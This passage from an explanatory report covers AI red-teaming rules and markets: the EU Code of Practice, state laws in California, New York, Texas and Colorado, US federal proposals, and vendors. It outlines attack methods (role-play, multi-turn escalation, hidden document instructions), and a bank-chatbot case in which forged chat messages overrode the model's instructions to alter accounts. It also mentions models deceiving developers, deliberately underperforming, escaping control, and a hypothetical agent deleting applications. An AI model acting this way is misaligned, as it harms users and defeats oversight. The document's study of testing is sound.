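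The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as long as the risk is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. One provider could read this as requiring tests for discrimination, which violates a fundamental right, while another could concentrate on pathogens.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, narrows the choice. It is voluntary, but a provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every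 signatory it covers must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or of people who make important decisions.

The Code names misalignment as a possible source of loss of control, along with deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Signatories must examine a model's "propensities," or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. That requirement goes beyond what the Alignment Research Center tested in GPT-4.

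When signatories look for further systemic risks, they must consider other harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, hateful content and images of child sexual abuse. They have to analyse these in depth only if they conclude that the risk from their model is systemic, which would rarely be the case for a chatbot that insults a customer.

Samwald and colleagues list red teaming as one of several suitable methods, alongside benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Signatories may choose their methods, but they must always include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they anticipate, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also try to defeat the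 model's safeguards, for example with jailbreaks or by training it further.

The Code is unusually specific about resources. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and says testers should have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' experience in the subject (Samwald et al.). Where appropriate, testers should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

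The Code also uses "red-teaming" in its older sense of trying to break into an organization's networks and buildings. Signatories should carry out "frequent red-teaming" of this kind to check their security. This is one of the chapter's standard security measures, and a company that omits it must achieve the same purpose another way. A frontier developer may therefore need one red team to attack its model and another to test whether the model could be stolen.

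Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe or they could not find suitable evaluators despite an early search. In that last case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the model, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings.

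Providers must put all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. The report must justify the release and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Officials can therefore check some of the testers' work, which outside readers of the early red-team studies usually could not do. The provider must normally submit the report by the day of release, but the AI Office may allow up to 15 more working days if it receives an interim version. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

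If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, or fix the problem and assess it again. But the company itself defines acceptable risk by setting the levels of capability that count as dangerous. It explains its choice to the AI Office, which gives officials something to challenge, though a company could still pass a hard test by setting lenient thresholds.

### California and New York

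California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

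Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks and whether they use third parties to do so. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the assessment results.

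The law mostly uses the word "assess" and does not require red teaming or prescribe any test. A developer chooses its own methods and thresholds, but the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's published framework. The law's rules on incidents come closest to describing an adversarial test. Developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. Without that exemption, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would have more to report than one that did not test for it.

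New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to describe their "testing procedure" and keep enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and agreed changes with legislators that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and it doesn't require red teaming by name either.

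### The renamed institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine AI systems from rival countries.

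Neither institute could compel a company to submit a model for testing, before or after its name changed. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give the American institute early access to their models. The new remits moved both institutes' focus away from bias and towards weapons, the opposite of the shift that critics attribute to corporate money. It is less clear whether the American remit covers loss of control. The Commerce Department did not include it among its examples, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude it for the same reason that NIST's demand for evidence did. Britain's institute continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

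### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration returned to testing after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The announcement alarmed officials, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models and states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing."

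Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then made a joint commitment with the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised independent audits and "robust internal controls," under what remained a system of self-regulation. They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor might attack a model or might only check that someone else did, so the value of this promise depends on the written limits of what the auditors may examine.

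Congress moved towards stricter rules over the same months. In June, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose summary called for independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December there were three major proposals. None had passed, and none would override stronger state laws.

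Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ over who tests and what happens next:

| Proposal | Who would test | What the result would decide |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
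| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Whether the developer gets the approval it needs for release |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Whether the model meets government standards; the Commerce Secretary could block it |

Hashim and colleagues call the work evaluation, testing and verification, never red teaming. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests the voluntary scheme has more force in practice than its formal terms give it.

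The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on loss of control. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because a model could escape control before any customer sees it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

### Which dangers the texts name

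Four of these texts are specific enough to compare by the dangers they name.

| Danger | Order 14110's interim list | NIST's profile | The EU Code's four risks | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the AI acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Self-replication only | No | Yes | Yes |
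| Manipulation or disinformation | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias and hateful content | No | Yes | Only if the provider finds the risk systemic | No |

The legally binding texts focus on catastrophic risk, and the text that gives bias and hateful content equal weight is voluntary. The complaint about compliance is therefore wrong about which way the law pushes frontier developers. A frontier developer that spent its whole testing budget on testing for rude answers would have trouble complying with European law.

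It is harder to say that the law caused any of this testing. Laboratories were already testing whether models could help people build weapons or could replicate themselves before the first of these texts appeared, and officials largely wrote existing practice into rules. The rules probably matter more for what they add, such as outside evaluators, deadlines and an official who reads the results. They also make it harder for a company to drop a test when money or time is short.

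A company that tests its model for help with pathogens will probably file the results in Brussels as a "model evaluation", the term used in Article 55 and the Code. If "evaluation" becomes the usual name for tests of the gravest dangers, "red teaming" could come to mean only the other tests. Anyone who counted only work called red teaming would then wrongly conclude that catastrophic testing had declined, even if it had grown.

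These rules cover very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a "handful of companies," Ripon Advance reports. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the full Code, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter alone. That chapter applies only to the "small number of providers" with the most advanced models. Meta isn't on the list, but the EU's AI Act still binds it if it offers such a model in Europe. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on one of these models would normally have none of these duties. Its obligations come from other laws, such as those of Texas and Colorado and the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

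## What do laws for ordinary companies reward?

A bank, shop or hospital that uses AI is usually a deployer, an organisation that runs a system built on someone else's model. Texas and Colorado passed laws under which a company that found its own violation by testing could escape a penalty, but they did not order deployers to red-team. Colorado repealed its version before it took effect. In both states, the reward covered only the harms in the law, which were mainly discrimination in Colorado and a longer list in Texas that includes encouragement to self-harm, sexual content and the misuse of face scans.

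### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Section 552.105(e) protects a company in such a suit if it "discovers a violation of this chapter" by one of four routes:

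- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there has been a violation;
- "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing";
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

The Act doesn't define red-team testing. A definition would make little difference here, because red teaming is only one example of "testing", and either a fixed set of automated questions or a month's work by specialists could count. The Act also has no rules about who should test, how long testing should last or what records to keep.

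But the defence depends on discovery. A company that pays for a cursory test and finds nothing gets no protection, so the clause does little to reward testing done purely for show. It doesn't strongly reward red teaming either, because an angry customer's email could count as feedback, and a company that reads its complaints might earn the same protection as one that hires a red team. The clause also sets no deadline for the discovery, so a court may have to decide whether a company can still qualify if it runs its first test after the attorney general's letter arrives.

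To use the internal-review defence in the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, a company must both discover the violation through that review and substantially comply with NIST's profile. Summaries can make the defence look broader. The law firm DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) presents substantial compliance as a separate defence.

### The 60-day chance to cure

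Under a separate section, 552.104, the attorney general must tell a company in writing which provisions it has broken and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general can't sue if, in that time, the company fixes the violation, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

Another law firm's summary, Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), lists this chance to cure among the Act's "safe harbors," or protections from enforcement. It works differently from the testing defence, though the label makes the two easy to confuse. The chance to cure comes before a lawsuit and depends on the fault being repaired, no matter who found it. After the attorney general has sued, a company can raise the testing defence, which depends on how it found the fault.

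Section 552.105(e) doesn't mention repairs. Read literally, it would protect a company whose red team found a violation in March and whose managers ignored the report until the attorney general sued in September. A judge might well resist that reading, since the Texas Legislature also told courts to interpret the law broadly to protect people from known and foreseeable risks.

### What the defence is worth

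Suppose a chain of shops uses AI cameras to recognise returning customers and offer them discounts. Testers try to fool the system and notice that it stores face scans of shoppers who never agreed. An older Texas law bars companies from capturing such data for commercial purposes without consent, and breaking that law also breaks the AI Act. The chain does not fix the violation in the time allowed, and the attorney general sues.

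| What the court finds | Penalty without the defence | Penalty with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| One curable violation that the company didn't cure | $10,000 to $12,000 | None |
| One uncurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 | None |
| A violation that continued for 30 days, at $2,000 to $40,000 a day | $60,000 to $1.2 million | None |

The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted each shopper separately, the total could be far higher.

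The chain saves this money only if the attorney general would otherwise have sued and won. If the chain puts the chance at 1 in 100, the defence is worth $800 to $2,000 for one uncurable violation and $600 to $12,000 for the 30-day violation. That wouldn't pay for much of an expert's time, so a company that decides to red-team its product probably has other reasons as well.

The defence also applies only to suits under section 552.105, so the chain could still face penalties under the older law. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had used facial recognition without people's consent.

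### Which tests the defence rewards

The defence covers only violations of the Act, so the Act's list of forbidden conduct determines which findings are worth anything to a company.

| What the Act forbids or requires | Who must comply | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| No encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Anyone | Yes |
| No unlawful discrimination | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Yes; unequal results alone are not enough |
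| No infringing constitutional rights | Anyone | Yes, as the system's sole purpose |
| No child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone | Yes, as the system's sole purpose |
| No sexual text conversations in the voice of a child | Anyone | Yes |
| No capturing biometric data, such as face scans, without consent | Companies, under the older law; government bodies, under a narrower rule | Not under the older law |
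| No social scoring | Government bodies | Yes |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Government bodies and health care providers | No |

Most of these rules depend on intent, which red teamers can't easily discover. They can show that a chatbot encourages a depressed user to self-harm, but not that its developer wanted it to. If nobody wanted it to, the company hasn't broken that rule and doesn't need the defence. The test report might still be useful as evidence that the behaviour was unexpected.

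This makes the Act an especially weak incentive to test for misalignment, which is unintended by definition. The Act also gives companies little reason to test for misuse, because another part of section 552.105(e) clears a company when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control aren't on the list. A company could run a pathogen test and call it red teaming, but the test would rarely uncover a violation of the Act and give the company the defence.

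The defence matters mainly after launch, since the attorney general can't collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. A company that finds a fault before launch can avoid a fine more simply by fixing it.

### Lawsuits outside the Act

Courts have had little time to interpret the defence. The attorney general's complaint website, where investigations under the Act start, wasn't running in late May, according to Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026). The Texas Legislature had given the attorney general's office until 1 September to set it up, and the office must give 60 days' notice before suing.

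Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI on 23 October 2026 under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The complaint accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters, Smalley reports. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company works with experts to reduce risks and build safeguards. The alleged harms resemble the first item on the AI Act's list, but the Act's testing defence doesn't apply under the deceptive-practices law, which lets the state seek up to $10,000 per violation.

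OpenAI is a frontier developer, but an ordinary company that advertises its chatbot as safe faces the same kind of claim. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton has also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox under consumer protection laws in the past year. In such cases, a red team report can help the company if it shows that the product is as safe as advertised, or help the state if it shows that the company knew otherwise.

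Paxton also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models. If he wins, a consumer protection suit will have forced OpenAI to undergo outside testing, which the AI Act doesn't require of anyone. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he filed the suit, with backing from Elon Musk, who owns a rival to ChatGPT. But the pressure on companies may well outlast him, because the state's newly elected attorney general and governor have promised more regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

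### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado offered a stricter version of the bargain in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which included unlawful unequal results as well as deliberate bias.

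A company sued under that Act could defend itself by proving that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or "adversarial testing or red teaming." It also had to prove that it complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's main framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Unlike Texas, Colorado tied the meaning of red teaming to NIST's definition or use of the term, although NIST's advice left companies plenty of freedom over what to test.

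The 2024 Act would have rewarded tests for bias. A red team might, for example, submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's age and see whether the system treats them differently. The Act mostly exempted chatbots that answer questions, as long as their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content and they played no substantial part in important decisions. A shop would have gained nothing under the Act by testing such a chatbot for rude answers.

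If a developer's tests showed that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, the developer had to tell the attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days. To make testing less risky, the Colorado General Assembly specified that running a system solely to check it for discrimination did not count as discrimination.

Companies never got to use the defence. The legislature delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce the Act over the summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

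DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation of AI, lists what it removed: the duty of care, deployers' risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general. The new law also removed the red-teaming defence.

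The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* relies mainly on disclosure to the people affected. A deployer must give notice that it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer a way to correct wrong data. It must also offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations, but the law doesn't require them to run tests to find more.

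Companies still have some reason to test for bias, because Colorado's existing laws against discrimination apply to these decisions. The new law divides fault between developers and deployers and voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. It also rules out compliance as a defence to a claim under another law.

The law keeps a 60-day cure period until 2030, but the attorney general doesn't have to offer it to a company that knowingly broke the rules. A test report could therefore hurt a company that ignored it, whereas under the literal reading of the Texas clause, the same report could protect the company.

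### Does the EU make deployers red-team?

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't require companies that deploy AI to red-team it, despite a common sales claim that the Act does. These rules cover AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system against preset measures and thresholds before it goes on the market. Article 15 requires the system to withstand attacks such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Red teaming is one sensible way to check this, but neither article mentions it. Article 26 doesn't include red teaming among the deployer's main duties, which are to follow the provider's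 instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious problems.

A deployer can become a provider, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants, and must then meet the provider's testing duties. The original provider must normally cooperate and give the new provider technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system.

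The rules also start later than the dates given in many older guides. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
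| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that tells an ordinary deployer in December 2026 that the high-risk rules require it to red-team now is wrong, because the rules don't impose that duty on ordinary deployers and won't yet apply.

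The Omnibus mentions red teaming, but as something the law allows. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards against it, which gives the provider a strong reason to try to break them. But testers who try to produce images of child abuse could break the law themselves. In the regulation's introductory text, the EU therefore states that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies.

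### Liability without an attacker

None of these AI laws would clearly have covered the best-known case of a company paying for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

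In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

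Moffatt wasn't trying to trick the chatbot, so a red team that spent a week on jailbreaks might never have asked about bereavement fares. An employee could have found the error in an afternoon by checking the chatbot's answers against the fare rules. That kind of check is accuracy testing, though many companies now call it red teaming. The airline was liable under ordinary negligence law, where a record of sensible tests can help a company show that it took care, even without a special defence.

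### More tests, aimed at what companies can be sued over

The best argument for a testing defence is that without one, companies may prefer not to look for faults. Testing creates a written record of faults that an opponent in court may obtain. In Texas, once someone complains through the official website, the attorney general can demand a company's performance measures and a list of the system's known limitations. A red team report may contain both. A defence gives companies less reason to fear finding a violation.

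Some evidence suggests that such laws encourage testing. DLA Piper advised companies to prepare for the Texas Act by setting up testing protocols and template documents, "including for adversarial testing and red teaming." But law firms can earn fees from such preparations, and the advice doesn't show how many companies followed it or whether their products became safer.

The defences also steer testing towards harms that the law already names. Suppose a recruitment company can pay for only one test of an AI agent that sorts job applications. The company could check whether the agent ranks older applicants lower, or whether it deletes difficult applications to finish sooner. Colorado's 2024 Act would have rewarded the company for finding and fixing age discrimination. It would not have rewarded the company for discovering the deletions, a small case of misalignment, unless they disproportionately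 affected a protected group.

These laws probably diverted little work from catastrophic risk, since the developer of the underlying model is better placed than the recruitment company to test whether the model helps with pathogens. A deployer is more likely to neglect the unintended behaviour of its own agents. That behaviour depends on the files and tools the deployer gives them, and the model's developer may never see it.

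## What do companies get when they buy AI red teaming?

A company that buys AI red teaming usually pays someone to look for ways to make its own product leak data, misuse connected tools, or give wrong, offensive or unauthorised answers. The company then gets a report and perhaps a second test after repairs. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, the introduction to a longer report by the market research firm Forrester, gives prices from about $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Sellers rarely mention weapons, and when they describe an agent going wrong, they usually attribute it to an attacker.

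Much of the public information about this market is sales material. It is good evidence of what sellers offer and what they think customers fear, but poor evidence that the tests work.

### Who sells the tests

Security vendors sell software that attacks a customer's AI system automatically. F5 (2025), an American networking and security company, advertises AI Red Team, which attacks with groups of AI agents and uses a library that gains more than 10,000 attack patterns a month. Consultancies such as Google's Mandiant sell experts' time. Bug bounty firms such as HackerOne run programmes in which clients pay outside hackers for the flaws they find. Start-ups such as Alice and Giskard specialise in testing and protecting AI systems.

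Larger companies have been buying the specialists:

| Firm | Buyer | Reported price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | About $500 million | Completed in July 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Completed in September 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | $300 million | Completed |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Announced in March 2026 |

Palo Alto Networks (2025) and F5 announced that their deals had closed, and *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* reports that the third did too. Some of the prices are less certain. The figure for Protect AI is an estimate by the news site GeekWire, repeated in Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025). The other two come from SecurityWeek and from Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster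 AI security features*. Promptfoo was reportedly worth $86 million after it raised money in July 2025 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*).

The three security companies now sell tests alongside software that blocks attacks on a running product. F5 advertises that customers can turn a test finding into a block "with a few clicks." This is convenient for customers, but it also lets F5 profit twice from a fault its software can block, first by selling the test and then by selling the software. F5 has less to gain from telling a bank that its chatbot should never have had access to customers' accounts.

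OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI will supply both the agents and the test. It plans to build Promptfoo's tools into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). The tools will test for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads), jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside company policy. They will also produce records that help customers meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations."

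Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say that large customers already insisted on adversarial tests, which *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* calls "the biggest blockers to shipping AI." In Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), Futurum Group analyst Mitch Ashley expects platforms that can't show control over their agents to face longer negotiations with corporate buyers. He thinks they will either buy that ability or lose deals. This is fairly direct evidence of compliance demand, although the founders had a company to sell.

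### Testing a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank has built a chatbot that answers customers' questions, changes their addresses and freezes lost cards. The steps below follow sellers' descriptions and the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws.

The bank and the testers first agree on the scope, the written limits of the test. The testers have three weeks to attack a copy of the chatbot that holds data on fictional customers. They may attack the web page and its connections to the account system, but not the bank's payment network. OWASP recommends involving legal, risk and security staff at this stage and agreeing on which results would count as a failure.

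The scope also determines whether the bank gets a test of its software, its model or both. Vectra AI's *AI red teaming explained*, a security vendor's guide, uses a financial chatbot to explain the difference. A penetration test would cover the web application, its connections to other systems and its login. An AI red team would try to make the chatbot reveal customers' data, give financial advice outside its remit or produce harmful content.

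The bank's teams then list the harms that worry them. The security team fears that one customer will see another's balance. The compliance team worries about investment advice that the bank has no licence to give, and the marketing team about a screenshot of the chatbot insulting someone. They are unlikely to ask whether the chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. The testers turn each fear into something they can check, such as whether the chatbot recommends a particular share.

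The testers then attack the chatbot by asking it directly for forbidden things, presenting the same requests as role-play, building up to them over several messages, and hiding instructions in a document it will read. They also examine the software around the model, which may be the weakest part.

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a case from Mandiant, where both authors work. A Mandiant team attacked a banking chatbot before launch and found two serious weaknesses. The first, an old kind of flaw, was an exposed connection that let the testers insert commands into a database and take control of its server. The second was that the chat history travelled back to the server in a form anyone could edit. The testers added fake messages that appeared to carry the system's authority. The model treated them as genuine and bypassed its original instructions,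 which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

### Why testers repeat an attack

Ordinary software usually fails the same way every time, but a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. Forrester therefore advises testers to run each prompt repeatedly and report the risk as a probability.

If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1 time in 100, this gives:

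| Number of tries | Chance of seeing the attack work at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A tester who tries this attack ten times will probably report that the chatbot resisted it, even though a thief who can keep opening new chats all night will probably get through. A 1 per cent success rate might be tolerable if the attack only produces rude jokes, but not if it lets someone take over accounts.

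If an attack fails 300 times in a row, a tester can say with about 95 per cent confidence that it works less than 1 per cent of the time on that version of the chatbot. The tester can't conclude that it never works, because an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would fail all 300 times in about three quarters of such tests.

Repeating attacks also takes effort away from trying different ones, and it can't reveal an attack that nobody thought to try. If the testers try 200 attacks 300 times each, they produce 60,000 conversations, too many for people to read. They can have another AI model judge the replies, but if that model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it could raise about 600 false alarms.

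### From findings to repairs

The testers rank attacks by the damage they could do as well as by how often they work. An attack that changes a stranger's address 1 per cent of the time would probably rank above one that produces a rude joke 40 per cent of the time. Check Point promises customers "attack paths," which trace how an attacker gets from a first message to a harmful result and identify the control that failed.

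The report also links the findings to outside frameworks. The forged chat history is a form of prompt injection, which OWASP lists among the main risks in language-model applications. OWASP also places red teaming under item Map 5.1 of NIST's AI risk framework, so the bank's compliance officer knows where to file the report. F5 sells "ready-made templates by regulatory framework" for this kind of work. The mapping lets an auditor or a business customer use the results without having seen the test, though it doesn't make the chatbot safer.

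Most of the repairs are ordinary engineering. Daniels and Muneer recommend cryptographically signing the chat history so that the bank can detect edits, and discarding any message from a customer's browser that is marked as coming from the system. They also recommend scanning the other components for known flaws and sending activity logs to the security staff. None of their five lessons involves retraining the model, which many deployers couldn't do.

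Finally, the testers repeat the attacks to see whether the repairs worked. If an attack originally succeeded in 10 per cent of tries and the repair did nothing, ten new tries would still all fail 35 per cent of the time. A bank that accepted ten failed attacks as proof would therefore often approve a useless repair. Check Point also advises retesting after any major change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions. The supplier may update the model even when the bank changes nothing.

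### Which harms sellers look for

OWASP's guide groups the risks of generative AI under six headings: adversarial attacks, alignment, data, interaction (such as hate speech and profanity), knowledge (such as invented facts) and agents. The guide uses "alignment" to mean that a system's outputs fit the organisation's values, whereas AI safety researchers are concerned with the system's aims. A chatbot that pushed customers into bad loans could be aligned in OWASP's sense if the bank valued the sales.

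OWASP also wants testers to treat the model itself as a possible adversary, which is closer to the researchers' worry, but the passage discusses harmful and misleading answers and doesn't mention hidden aims. The guide's main lists of risks omit weapons, which it mentions only briefly in a comparison of methods for identifying threats. It does refer readers to NIST's generative AI profile, which covers weapons.

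The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets out twelve categories of threat in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). They include permission hijacking, goal manipulation, memory poisoning, ways around human oversight, and collusion between agents, according to AppSec Adventures' *CSA Playbook Empowers Continuous Red‑Teaming of Agentic AI Systems* (2025). OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* adds the exploitation of an agent's false beliefs and the abuse of the software that coordinates several agents. Waters (2025), in *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems*, quotes the Alliance's researchers as saying they focused on real uses in finance, healthcare and industrial automation.

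Some of these names resemble researchers' fears about loss of control, but most describe what an outsider does to an agent, such as hijacking its permissions or changing its goal. An agent that abandons its goal on its own could pass a test for these attacks. Tests of human oversight are useful in both cases, because an operator needs to be able to stop an agent whatever made it go wrong.

Check Point divides its service into three domains. "Safety" covers toxic and brand-damaging output, "responsible AI" covers breaches of law and policy, and "security" covers leaks, unauthorised actions and misuse of tools. The table compares Check Point's service and OpenAI's plans for Promptfoo with the two guides.

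| Harm | OWASP | Cloud Security Alliance | Check Point | Promptfoo, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand damage | As toxic or abusive output | Not in the summaries | Named under "safety" | Not named |
| Legal breach | Regulation helps to shape the test | Not in the summaries | Named under "responsible AI" | Through compliance records |
| Data leakage | Yes | Possible result of hijacked permissions | Yes | Yes |
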